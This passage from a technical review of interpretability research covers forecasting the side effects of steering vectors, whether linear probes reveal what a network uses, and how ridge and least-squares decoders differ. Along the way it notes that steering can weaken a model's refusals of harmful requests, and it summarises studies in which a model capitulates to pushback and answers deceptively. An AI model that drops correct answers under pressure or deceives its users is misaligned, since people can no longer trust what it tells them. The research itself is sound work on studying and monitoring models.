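Measures of how far the merged model's hidden activations deviated from a reference did rank the four methods well. Larger deviations went with worse behaviour, with rank correlations between −0.8 and −1.0 in the smaller model and −1.0 on mathematics and coding tests in the larger one. With only four methods, however, a random ordering would be perfect one time in 24. The measures also require the merged model, so they can help choose among finished merges but cannot forecast how a new one will behave.

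## Forecasting the side effects of steering

A steering vector that makes a chatbot more concise can also make it seem less expert, and one that makes it more compliant can weaken its refusals of harmful requests. Ong and colleagues tested whether linear decoders can forecast such side effects before anyone steers the model. They studied Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and their 67 behaviours include showing empathy, using analogies, writing unit tests and refusing borderline requests.

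### Measuring the side effects

For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues wrote about 50 pairs of prompts, one to elicit the behaviour and one to suppress it. They averaged the differences in activations within the pairs and scaled the result to length 1 to get the steering direction v_i. They added it at every token, at one layer near the middle of the network (layer 16 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B).

Steering too strongly makes the text incoherent, so the researchers first found the widest range of strengths at which each vector left the text coherent. They steered at five strengths within that range on 96 prompts, which covered six settings such as coding help, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests, and sampled four answers per prompt at each strength. Across all 67 behaviours, this produced about 128,000 texts per model (67 × 96 × 5 × 4 = 128,640). Another model, Gemma-4-31B, graded every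 text on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores as steering strength increased. M_ij is the average slope over prompts when they steered behaviour i and graded behaviour j. Because the range of usable strengths differs between vectors, they multiplied each slope by the width w_i of the range:

Δ_ij = w_i M_ij

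If the range of strengths is 0.1 wide and the score rises by 3 points per unit of strength, the side effect is 0.3 points. The 67 scores are function coordinates, and each row of the table gives the measured change from one intervention.

Steering reliably moved the intended behaviour for 52 vectors in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. Only these vectors count as sources of side effects, but all 67 behaviours count as targets. Between 33% and 50% of the source–target pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median significant effect was 0.20–0.25 points. The largest in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering towards clear explanations of policy made the model show more initiative by volunteering more than the user had asked for. In a small control experiment, steering in random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points,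 even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in each model's table of side effects. It ranges from giving more examples, explanations and suggestions to giving short, minimal answers. This pattern does not seem to come from the judge's habits, because the strongest pattern in the judge's scores for unsteered text accounted for only 9–10% of their variance.

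### Why similarity between directions is not enough

A common way to check for side effects is to compute the cosine similarity between two steering directions. But cosine similarity is symmetric, like any other measure of similarity:

f(v_i, v_j) = f(v_j, v_i)

A forecast based only on this number is the same whichever of the two behaviours is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough, so any such forecast gets the sign of at least one of these effects wrong.

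When each behaviour's effect on the other was significant, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of pairs, depending on the model. When Ong and colleagues split the prompts into random halves, 95–100% of these opposite-sign pairs kept both signs in both halves, so noise does not explain the difference in sign.

The argument limits symmetric scores, but such a score could still predict the correct sign for up to 87–91% of these effects, by getting one sign right in every opposite-signed pair and both right in all the others. Raw cosine similarity did much worse than symmetry requires, explaining at most 19% of the variance in held-out side effects. The best of several variants explained 23%, but the best variant differed between models, so choosing it required the measurements that the forecast was meant to replace.

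Cosine similarity to the refusal direction also failed as a safety check. Vectors more similar to that direction did not increase refusals more in any of the three models. A vector can therefore be nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction and still change how often the model refuses.

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, created side effects to test the role of overlap. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on documents about three invented characters, each with two traits. One character, for example, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Steering the model towards the first trait also brought out the second in up to 60–90% of answers, depending on the character. Steering did not have this effect in a model that had not seen the documents. When they removed the second trait's direction from the steering vector, the trait still appeared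 in up to 60–80% of answers, so something other than overlap at the steered layer linked the two traits. These percentages are the best results from a search over layers and steering strengths, and most settings had weaker effects.

### The forecast

Ong and colleagues forecast side effects with two kinds of linear map, which they fitted to between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered texts per model. The first is a decoder r_j for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's score from the activations four or five layers after the steered one. The second is a propagation map A (W in the paper), which estimates those later activations from the activations at the steered layer. They fitted A by ridge regression with penalty strength λ.

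The map turns the steering direction v_i into an estimated shift Av_i at the later layer, and the decoder reads the predicted change from it:

predicted effect of steering i on behaviour j = r_j · (Av_i)

The Jacobian lens could also carry the shift forward, using average derivatives instead of a fit to ordinary activations.

An invented case with two features shows how the forecast can differ between the two directions of a pair. Let the steering directions for thoroughness (T) and uncertainty disclosure (U) be

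v_T = (1, 0) and v_U = (0.6, 0.8)

Let the rows of A be (1, −2) and (0.5, 1), and let the decoders be r_T = (1, 0) and r_U = (0, 1). Then

Av_T = (1, 0.5)

Av_U = (0.6 − 1.6, 0.3 + 0.8) = (−1, 1.1)

The predicted effect of steering T on U is r_U · (Av_T) = 0.5, and the predicted effect of steering U on T is r_T · (Av_U) = −1. The cosine similarity is 0.6 in both directions. Without the propagation map A, the second prediction would be r_T · v_U = 0.6, which has the opposite sign.

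The forecast for how steering behaviour A affects behaviour B uses A's steering direction and B's decoder, so it can differ from the forecast for how steering B affects A. The method can also forecast side effects on the 15 to 20 behaviours per model that steering could not reliably change, because these still have decoders.

### How accurate the forecast was

The main test held out one steering vector at a time and predicted all of its side effects. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects, which is 1 if the two orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. The test included only the behaviours that the decoders could detect well in unsteered text, which were 42, 37 and 46 of the 67 in the three models.

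The table compares the forecast with other methods. Whitened cosine corrects for directions in which activations vary a lot anyway, then computes cosine similarity. The direct probe applies the decoder to the steering direction without the propagation map. The per-target average predicts that a behaviour will change by its average change under the other vectors. The nearest neighbour method copies the side effects of the most similar vector. The measured-shift readout applies the decoders to the shift that steering actually caused.

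| Method | What it requires | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | Steering directions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine | Directions and unsteered activations | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Direct probe | Unsteered text | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Forecast with propagation map | Unsteered text | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Per-target average | Measured side effects of other vectors | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
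| Nearest neighbour | Measured side effects of other vectors | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Measured-shift readout | Running the steered model | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Reliability of the measurements | Repeated measurement | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

A second test held out one target behaviour at a time. The forecast achieved a modest correlation of 0.27–0.37, compared with 0.14–0.23 for raw cosine and a reliability of 0.79–0.89. Its advantage over raw cosine was statistically significant in five of the six comparisons across both tests. Given two target behaviours, the forecast ordered their side effects correctly 58–62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

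These scores also benefit from some steering data. The decoders and the map were fitted only to unsteered text, but Ong and colleagues chose the map's penalty λ by how well the forecasts matched the measured side effects of the other behaviours. With a fixed λ, the first test's scores fell to 0.27 and 0.33 in the two Gemma models, and the forecast did worse than the direct probe in Gemma-3-12B. Qwen's score stayed at 0.35. The fixed-λ scores are a fairer guide for someone who has no steering measurements. Copying λ from another model may not help, since the best values for the Gemma models were hundreds of times larger than the best value for Qwen.

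The forecast did better at predicting whether a behaviour would increase or decrease. Among the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. But raw cosine got 66–75% right among the effects it ranked highest. In a matched comparison, the forecast was ahead by 1 to 4 percentage points, which is too little to rule out chance. The small gap is less surprising because a symmetric score like cosine fails only on the opposite-signed pairs, which are a minority. The forecast has clearer advantages in ranking the side effects and in covering behaviours with no working steering vector.

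### Where the errors come from

Forecast errors can come from the propagation map or the decoders. The measured-shift readout separates the two by replacing the map's estimated shift with the actual one, which should raise the score a lot if the map is the main problem. The score rose from 0.39 to 0.45 in Gemma-3-12B and fell slightly in the other two models. Using the fixed-λ forecast, Ong and colleagues attribute 79–90% of the gap between the score and the reliability limit to the decoders in the Gemma models, and all of it in Qwen.

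They then refitted the decoders to predict the measured side effects from the measured shifts, leaving out the vector under test. These decoders scored 0.65–0.70, so the later layer holds much more linear information about side effects than the original decoders extracted. This result suggests that the readout slopes decoders learn from ordinary text often differ from the causal slopes that matter under steering. The refitted decoders need measured side effects and a run of the steered model, so they can't replace the forecast.

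An estimated shift can work better than the real one. Ong and colleagues suggest that this is because steering pushes activations outside the range the decoders were trained on, while the estimated shift stays closer to ordinary activations. Consistent with this, the λ that gave the best forecasts was larger in every model than the λ that best reconstructed the later activations. The map for Qwen explained only 52% of the variance in those activations, compared with 88% and 92% in the Gemma models, yet using a map improved forecasts most for Qwen.

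### Predicting the size of side effects

The forecast ranks side effects but does not give their size in points on the judge's scale. It is also poor at finding the largest ones. When each method flagged five behaviours per vector, 25–34% of those flagged by the forecast were among the largest tenth of effects, compared with 42–54% for the per-target average.

The average works well here because the size of an effect depends more on which behaviour is graded than on which one is steered. The graded behaviour alone explained 34–49% of the variance in effect size, and the steered behaviour alone explained 5–15%. Initiative and the use of examples, for instance, changed a lot under several different vectors. A decoder fitted to ordinary text has no direct information about how easily steering changes a behaviour. Someone who already has measurements for other vectors could use the averages to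 decide which behaviours to check, and the decoder's forecast to predict whether each will increase or decrease.

The propagation map gives some information about a vector's total side effects. The length of Av_i had rank correlations of 0.51–0.79 with the vectors' average side effects. Part of this correlation reflects the steering strengths, since disruptive vectors had lower strengths. With strength controlled for, the correlations were about 0.6 in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen but only 0.27 (not statistically significant) in Gemma-3-4B.

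### Limits of the evidence

Scores are higher when the test includes only behaviours that the decoders detect well. On all 67 targets, the forecast scored 0.22, 0.30 and 0.27 in the three models. The per-target average scored higher than the forecast in Gemma-3-4B (0.26), and the direct probe scored slightly higher than the forecast in Gemma-3-12B (0.32).

The results also depend on the AI judge, which supplied both the scores for fitting the decoders and the measured side effects. A second judge from another model family agreed closely on a subset of texts, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Agreement with people is less certain. One researcher rated 15 behaviours by correcting a language model's draft ratings, without seeing the judge's scores. The correlation with the judge reached the preset threshold of 0.70 for only four behaviours. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a study of steering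 in Llama 3.1 8B, points out that AI judges might favour exaggerated answers over subtle ones. It also notes that behaviours that seem unsteerable at one layer may respond at another, which could apply to some of the vectors Ong and colleagues excluded.

Hahm and colleagues' experiment points to a further problem for any decoder fitted to unsteered text. Before steering, the model with the invented characters never showed either trait in its answers. A decoder for the second trait would therefore have had no examples to learn from, even though a single steering vector could produce the trait. To fit one, researchers would need prompts that bring the trait out, so they would need some idea of what to look for.

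### Side effects of steering single latents

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, by Evan Duan, predicts how clean the effect of steering a sparse-autoencoder latent will be, rather than which behaviours will change. Duan steered 300 latents in each of four models by adding the latent's direction to the activations at the last token, then measured the stability and spread of the effects. Stability is how consistent the change in the logits is across texts, measured by cosine similarity with the average change. Spread is the number of latents at a later layer whose activations move by more than 0.05.

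Ridge regression predicts the side effects from properties of the latent that one can compute without steering it. These include the lengths of its vectors, how crowded its direction is (its average similarity to the nearest other directions in the dictionary), which latents are active alongside it, and its direct effect on the logits through the output weights. Unlike Ong and colleagues' decoders, this regression is trained on measured side effects, so one must steer some latents before predicting the side effects of steering the others.

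The table compares these predictors with a baseline that uses only how strongly the latent activates on ordinary text. The numbers are rank correlations on held-out latents.

| Model | Stability: forecast | Stability: baseline | Spread: forecast | Spread: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
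| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | −0.02 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

A second baseline, how often the latent is active, did even worse on average. The forecasts of spread succeed partly by predicting how strongly steering affects the model. In Llama, the latents' directions differ in length, and adding a longer one changes the activations more. Length alone had a correlation of 0.73 with the size of the change in the logits. Dividing spread by the size of this change lowered the forecast's correlation from 0.63 to 0.47, still about twice the baseline's 0.23.

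Duan also used the forecasts to choose latents, and steered those predicted to be cleanest and least clean, 25 to 32 in each group, on new texts. In GPT-2, the predicted-clean group had higher stability (0.61 against 0.54) and less spread per unit of effect (3.5 against 4.0). Only stability clearly improved in Pythia, and only spread in Llama. In Gemma, spread was slightly lower, which differences in the strength of the effect may partly explain.

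The method transferred between models better than any particular predictor. Duan fitted a new regression for each model, and the most useful predictor varied. For spread, it was crowding in GPT-2 and the direct effect on the logits in Pythia and Llama. Even within Llama, results changed when a dictionary of about 128,000 latents replaced one of about 32,000. The predictions remained well above the baselines, but choosing latents with the full set of predictors no longer significantly improved either stability or spread.

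*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the crowding around a latent predicts how strongly one must steer it to raise a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In most of the Gemma-2 tests, latents in more crowded regions needed less strength, with rank correlations as strong as −0.55. The correlation was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, at −0.27 or closer to zero. In Qwen3-8B, it disappeared among the latents that reached the 10-point threshold, and the latents that never reached it tended to be in more crowded regions. As with Ong and colleagues' forecast, crowding helped to rank the latents but predicted almost nothing about the actual strengths.

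Khan and colleagues' explanation is that steering one latent also pushes along the directions of its neighbours. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, a push of 5 along one is also a push of 2 along the other. This helps when the neighbours promote the same behaviour, and in Gemma-2-9B the neighbours of easily steered latents were about 3.4 times as aligned with refusal as the neighbours of other latents. The same mechanism could make easily steered latents more prone to side effects, and in GPT-2 Duan found more spread from latents in crowded regions. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, so whether easily steered latents have more of them remains to be tested.

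## Information a decoder can read but the network does not use

A forecast made with a decoder assumes that the network uses the information the decoder reads, but a decoder can be accurate even when the network does not use that information. Barez and colleagues point out that the decoder may have learned something that is only correlated with the quantity it is meant to read, as a word's frequency is correlated with its part of speech.

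### Decodability, steerability and faithfulness

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* defines three tests of increasing difficulty. Weak decodability, mentioned earlier, requires only accurate readings on familiar data. A quantity is strongly decodable if the same decoder, without refitting, stays accurate when someone changes the inputs on which the quantity depends. It is steerable if editing the activations to give a new reading makes the network act as it would if the quantity really had that value. The edit for changing the reading by δ is

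h → h + (δ/‖w‖²)w

where w contains the decoder's weights. The reading changes by exactly δ, because w·w = ‖w‖².

The study applied these tests to π0.5, a model that controls a simulated robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. The decoders predicted the fraction of a task's time remaining, which falls from 1 to 0 as the robot works. A decoder on an early layer achieved an R² of 0.95. But when the researchers changed only the instruction, from one fruit to another, its output hardly changed, so it probably relied on the images alone. They then fitted a decoder to a later layer, using extra examples in which a swapped instruction counted as no progress. This decoder did respond to the instruction, though its R² on ordinary data was only 0.33. The robot, however, ignored such swaps and still reached for the original fruit in all ten test episodes.

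To test whether they could steer the robot, the researchers edited the early layer so that the decoder's reading moved forward by a fifth of the task. The readings from later layers did not change, and the robot's actions stayed far from those of the later stage. The test covered only one direction, one layer and one strength. The direction also came from the early layer, where the decoder's reading had not depended on the instruction, so it remains unknown whether a direction from the decoder that responds to instructions could steer the robot.

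Intervention faithfulness, the measure that Emneby and colleagues use, compares the output with a known correct answer instead of with the network's response to a real change of input. If f is the original value, δ the intended change, g(f + δ) the correct output for the new value and ỹ the network's actual output after the edit, the intervention error is

E‖ỹ − g(f + δ)‖²

By this standard, a network that is wrong about someone's birth year can appear unfaithful even along a direction that it uses.

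### Why a higher decoding score cannot settle the question

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe the problem in terms of causal inference. A high decoding score shows that at least one linear decoder can predict the quantity. But two networks can produce the same activations on every ordinary input even though only one of them uses the quantity, as in the earlier example of two units that are always equal. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. An intervention can similarly reveal the difference between the two networks.

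An earlier layer might encode a concept that affects both a later layer's activations and, by a separate route, whether a chatbot refuses a request. A decoder on the later layer would then predict refusals well, although changing those activations might have no effect on refusals. A pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of models found that readers could take about half the claims to mean more than the evidence supported.

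If an intervention that adds a vector makes a chatbot refuse more often, the vector gives some control over refusal, but other vectors might do the same, and this one might also change other concepts. These uncertainties matter less for forecasting than for explaining how the network works, because forecasting requires only the effect on behaviour.

*Decodability is Not Causality* gives an example of different decoders fitting the same data. The researchers trained logistic decoders, which predict a category instead of a number, to tell whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100% at every strength of the regularization penalty. They then compared the 30 sparse-autoencoder latents with the most weight in each decoder. Of the top 30 in the decoder with no penalty, 23 remained in the top 30 under a weak penalty,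 18 under a stronger one, and only 4 under the strongest. Accuracy is therefore weak evidence of which latents the network relies on.

### How least squares inflates quiet directions

Emneby and colleagues explain why an unpenalised decoder is especially likely to point in a direction that the network does not use. They rewrite the activations in terms of their principal components, which are uncorrelated with each other across the data. The fit then splits into a separate problem for each component. For one of them, let zⱼ be its value on example j and fⱼ the value of the quantity, both with their averages subtracted. The best weight w minimises

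Σⱼ (wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σⱼ zⱼ² + λ) = Σⱼ zⱼfⱼ. Dividing both sides by the number of examples, n, gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

where the covariance is between the component and the quantity, and the variance is the component's own.

Ordinary least squares has λ = 0, so it divides by the variance alone. Even a component unrelated to the quantity has a small covariance with it by chance, typically σ_vσ_f/√n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the quantity. Dividing by the variance σ_v² gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ_v√n), which grows without limit as σ_v approaches zero.

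The table shows an invented case with 10,000 examples, a quantity with a standard deviation of 1, and a ridge penalty of λ = 1,000, so λ/n = 0.1. The network uses only the loud component. The other two have covariances about as large as chance would produce.

| Component | Variance | Covariance | Least-squares weight | Ridge weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud, used | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.244 |
| Quiet, unused | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.001 |
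| Very quiet, unused | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.0001 |

Least squares gives the very quiet component 40 times the weight of the loud component, which is the one the network uses. This hardly affects the readings on ordinary inputs, because a typical value of the very quiet component is only 0.001, which adds 0.01 to the reading, while the loud component adds about 0.5. But it has a large effect on steering. Raising the reading by 1 along the least-squares decoder's weights moves the loud component by only 0.0025, and nearly all of the increase comes from the very quiet component. Doing the same with the ridge decoder moves the loud component by 4.1.

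As λ grows, the weights in ridge regression become proportional to each component's covariance with the predicted quantity, so a component that varies a lot but is unrelated to that quantity still gets almost no weight.

### Two networks with a known right answer

Emneby and colleagues tested this on a small transformer and on Llama-2-7B. The small transformer had learned to predict the output of a hidden Markov model, which moved between three hidden states and produced a visible symbol at each step. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state, given the symbols so far. These are the probabilities to decode, and a formula gives the correct prediction for any set of them. The researchers shifted the activations towards chosen probabilities and compared the network's predictions with the correct ones.

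The Llama experiment used pairs of people, such as one born in the 1920s and one born in the 1980s. It measured how far Llama's activations for each person extended along the decoder's direction, then replaced the first person's value with the second's. If the direction is faithful, Llama's expected decade for the first person should move towards the 1980s.

The comparison method is distributed alignment search, which finds a direction by adjusting it until interventions along it give the right output. The search does not take into account how well a decoder can read information from that direction. All errors in the table are mean squared errors. For the small transformer, the angles are between planes instead of single directions.

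| Network | Method | Decoding error | Intervention error | Angle to the alignment-search result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.002 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | Alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.002 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
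| Llama-2-7B | Alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

In both networks, the least-squares decoder had the lowest decoding error, but moving the activations along it had almost no effect. Its intervention error in Llama was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Ridge roughly halved this error, but the typical miss was still 2.7 decades, compared with 3.7 for no intervention.

The decoders' weights were where the theory predicts. In the small transformer, a single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the least-squares decoder's squared weight. In Llama, the weight was spread over many components that individually had no effect on the output. To check whether they had an effect in combination, Emneby and colleagues ran the alignment search within the 100 components with the most weight, and found no direction that changed the output much.

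These results somewhat overstate how well ridge performs. In the main experiments, the researchers fitted and scored the decoders on the same data, and they chose the λ with the lowest intervention error from about a dozen values. But this selection alone probably doesn't explain the result. They fitted each candidate only to decode, and unrelated directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular, so an angle of 26° is unlikely to arise by chance.

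Choosing λ is a bigger problem for forecasting, because someone who wants to predict an intervention does not yet have its results. The usual substitute is to choose the λ that gives the lowest decoding error on held-out data. In a side check that held out a fifth of the data, this would have worked for Llama. The least-squares error rose from 0.05 on the fitting data to 0.38 on the held-out data, while the ridge error barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28. The method would have failed for the small transformer, where least squares still had the lower held-out error, 0.0004 against 0.005, but had no effect on the output. Held-out data reveal only the correlations that do not recur, and a correlation can recur reliably in activations that the network never uses.

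*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found a similar conflict for yes-or-no concepts, this time on held-out data. It varied a ridge-like penalty in three language models. With a small penalty, the direction corrects for how much the activations vary within each class, and with a very large one it becomes the difference between the class averages. Decoding worked best when the penalty was close to the average variance within a class. The AUROC, which is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, was then 96–98%, compared with 50% for guessing. Steering worked best with penalties 10 to 316 times that variance.

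The study compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, a direction near the best decoder shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference between averages did. For sentiment, the best decoders seemed to steer about as well as that difference, but they had been fitted to long reviews, while the steering prompts contained only the reviews' first 24 words and a closing phrase. When the researchers fitted the directions to the steering prompts, the direction with a penalty equal to the average variance was only 22–54% as effective as the difference between averages.

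### Where a truth decoder and the network overlap

The truth decoder in *Decodability is Not Causality* is harder to judge because its direction does affect behaviour. The model was told to answer deceptively, and removing the whole direction from its activations flipped 18% of its true-or-false answers. The study tested whether the latents most aligned with the decoder produce that effect.

Across the whole dictionary, a latent's alignment with the decoder is only weakly related to the answer's sensitivity to it, with a rank correlation of 0.10. In the ablation experiment described earlier, removing latents that ranked highly on both measures flipped far more answers than removing those that ranked highly only for the decoder. The gap was smaller in five repeat runs with 23 latents in each set. On average, ablation flipped 10.5% of answers for the first set and 5.9% for the second, compared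 with 1.0% for random latents.

The study also recorded how much each ablation changed the decoder's reading, so the predicted changes can be compared with the measured ones. The table covers sets of 16 latents.

| How the researchers chose the latents | Relative change in the decoder's reading | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the decoder and activation | 0.40 | 17.6% |
| Alignment with the decoder only | 0.16 | 6.1% |
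| Sensitivity of the answer only | 0.06 | 5.4% |
| On both the alignment and sensitivity lists | 0.05 | 12.1% |
| At random | 0.002 | 0.8% |

The decoder's reading correctly identifies the sets with the largest and smallest effects. It is seriously wrong about only one set, the shared latents. Removing them changed the reading a third as much as removing the merely aligned latents, but flipped twice as many answers. Sensitivity alone predicted the effects no better than alignment alone, probably because the answer is very sensitive to some latents that are almost inactive, so removing them changes little.

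In one run, 86 of the 90 flipped answers went from "true" to "false", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the flips did not make the model more honest. The ablation seems to have removed evidence for answering "true", regardless of the facts. These results come from one layer of one model.

### Causal effect without good decoding

A decoder can also fail to read information from activations that the network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes on a grid. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, each with its own token, and has a class token that gathers information from the whole image for the final answer.

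One experiment used an image of objects A and B, and a copy with B removed. In the middle layers, patching the activations of A's token from the two-object image into the run on the one-object image changed the network's answer from one object to two, and the opposite patch changed it from two to one. Both images show A in the same place, so A's token must have carried some information about the rest of the image, although linear decoders read the total count poorly from object tokens in those layers.

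In the final layers, decoders read the count from object tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. Decoders could already read the count from the class token with more than 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that in the middle layers the class token is still receiving information from the object tokens. If so, new information would overwrite a patched class token, but a patched object token would pass its content on. By the final layers, the class token has stopped receiving this information, so the network does not use the object tokens' accurate counts.

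A decoder on the class token in a middle layer would predict that the patch changes the answer by one object, when the answer would not change. A decoder on A's token in the same layer might predict little change when the answer would flip.

The object tokens could contain the count even when a linear decoder reads it poorly, either in a non-linear form or shared among several tokens. Tests with more objects suggest that each token holds only part of the count. Patching one object's token from a three-object image into a one-object image raised the network's answer to 2 but never to 3. This pattern held in 20 pairs of very simple images, all tested on one network.

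### Why random features decode well

Alain and Bengio's probes on an untrained network, described earlier, showed that a linear decoder can work before the network has learned anything. For example, suppose the input is a single number z and the features are a thousand waves, cos(aᵢz + bᵢ), with random frequencies aᵢ and offsets bᵢ. Over a limited range, a weighted sum of enough waves can closely match almost any smooth curve, including the straight line y = z. A linear decoder can therefore read z from these features, as well as z² or sin z.

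*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) uses a general version of this argument, in which the decoding error shrinks towards zero as the number of random features grows. In the paper's simulation, about 100 features from an untrained network were enough to decode two hidden quantities almost perfectly. Decoding was less accurate on real images. A decoder read the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes from the 768 features of DINOv3, a trained image network, with an R² of 0.88. With an untrained copy of the network, the R² was 0.33 using the same ridge penalty and 0.66 using one chosen by cross-validation, so the apparent benefit of training depends a lot on how one fits the baseline.

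To distinguish a learned structure from a merely rich set of features, Kutluozen and colleagues also predict the features from the quantities. The R² of this reverse fit is the share of the features' total variance that the quantities explain. For example, if the quantity is one of ten uncorrelated features with equal variance, the decoder's R² is 1 but the reverse R² is 0.1.

In the simulation, two trained networks with 1,024 features both had a decoding R² of 1.000. The reverse R² was 0.99 for the one trained with a penalty on large weights, 0.78 for the one trained without it, and about 0.2 for an untrained network. The penalty discouraged storing the quantities in directions along which the features vary little, because reading those directions takes large weights.

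Reverse R² can also be low because there are few quantities and many features. With r quantities, reverse R² cannot exceed the share of the features' variance in their top r principal components. For DINOv3 in one of the two drawing styles, this ceiling was 0.61. The trained network reached 0.21, or 35% of the ceiling, and untrained copies reached 5%. Among three sizes of DINOv3, the largest gave the best decoding of the positions (0.91, against 0.86 for the smallest) but the lowest reverse R² (0.17, against 0.26). On two other sets of images, training improved decoding but lowered the reverse R².

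The reverse fit shows whether a quantity dominates the features, but this is a correlation and does not show that the network uses the quantity. In Llama, the faithful ridge direction for birth year had a variance of 3.8, while the highest-variance component had a variance of about 25,600. A reverse fit would probably score birth year near zero, even though interventions along that direction change the model's answer. Kutluozen and colleagues expect steering directions from networks with low scores to work less well on unfamiliar inputs, but they have not tested this.

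### Natural changes and first filters

A decoder can still be useful when the network does not use the information it reads, as long as the features change in the way they did when the decoder was fitted. In the robot study, the progress decoder could not steer the robot, but the researchers used it to detect failures by comparing its reading with the progress a normal run would have made by then. If half the usual time has passed and the decoder indicates that 80% of the task remains, the robot is probably stuck.

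The disturbed episodes had noise, blur, colour shifts or hidden areas in their camera images. The progress detector was trained without disturbed images, yet it separated these episodes from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.96. Detectors trained on some kinds of disturbance and tested on the others reached 0.86 and 0.89. On new tasks, the progress detector scored 0.85 and the best trained detector scored 0.92. These results are good evidence that the progress detector can be used for monitoring when something in the world changes the inputs, but they do not suggest that the same decoder could predict the effect of editing the activations.

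Decoders may also help researchers choose which directions to test. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that separates cases where a chatbot gives up a correct answer under pushback from cases where it keeps the answer. They then ablated the direction in three models and measured how often each model switched to a wrong answer.

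| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in switches to a wrong answer (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.63 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.78 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

All three directions decoded better than chance in a shuffled-label test, but only the one that decoded best had a clear effect when ablated. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that decoding quality predicts causal relevance. Three models from two families are too few to establish that, and the interval for the smallest model includes an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. They did not run the ablation on a fourth model, with an AUROC of 0.72, which would have been a useful test.

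Results from the truth decoder support filtering more strongly. Latents that ranked highly only for the decoder still flipped about six times as many answers as random latents did, and choosing latents by both activation and alignment had nearly three times the effect of choosing by alignment alone. Ong and colleagues also relied on decoders fitted to unsteered text when they forecast the side effects of steering, with modest success. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a decoder narrowed the search for the most influential layer in Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model. The decoder's accuracy was perfect at layer 5, where interventions had the largest effect, but it was also high throughout layers 0 to 15, so accuracy alone could not identify that layer.

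Passing the filter does not guarantee that an intervention will work. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) started with a decoder that predicted, before a model answered, whether the answer would be correct. It then tested seven ways of turning this signal into a steering direction, including the decoder's weights, the difference between class averages, and directions trained to raise the score of the correct answer. None consistently improved answers to new questions, although the tests were small. One possible reason is that such a decoder mainly detects how hard a question is, and changing that signal does not make the question easier.

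A filter based on decoding can also reject candidates that the network uses. In the counting network, it would have rejected the object tokens in the middle layers, where patching changed the answer, and kept those in the final layers, where patching did not change it.

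## When features and function change separately

Even a decoder that reads exactly what a network uses can fail after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can change both the hidden activations and the way later layers use them. For example, a network with one hidden unit computes h = w₁x and y = w₂h, so y = w₂w₁x. With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, the hidden unit is 2x, the output is 6x, and the perfect decoder is 3h.

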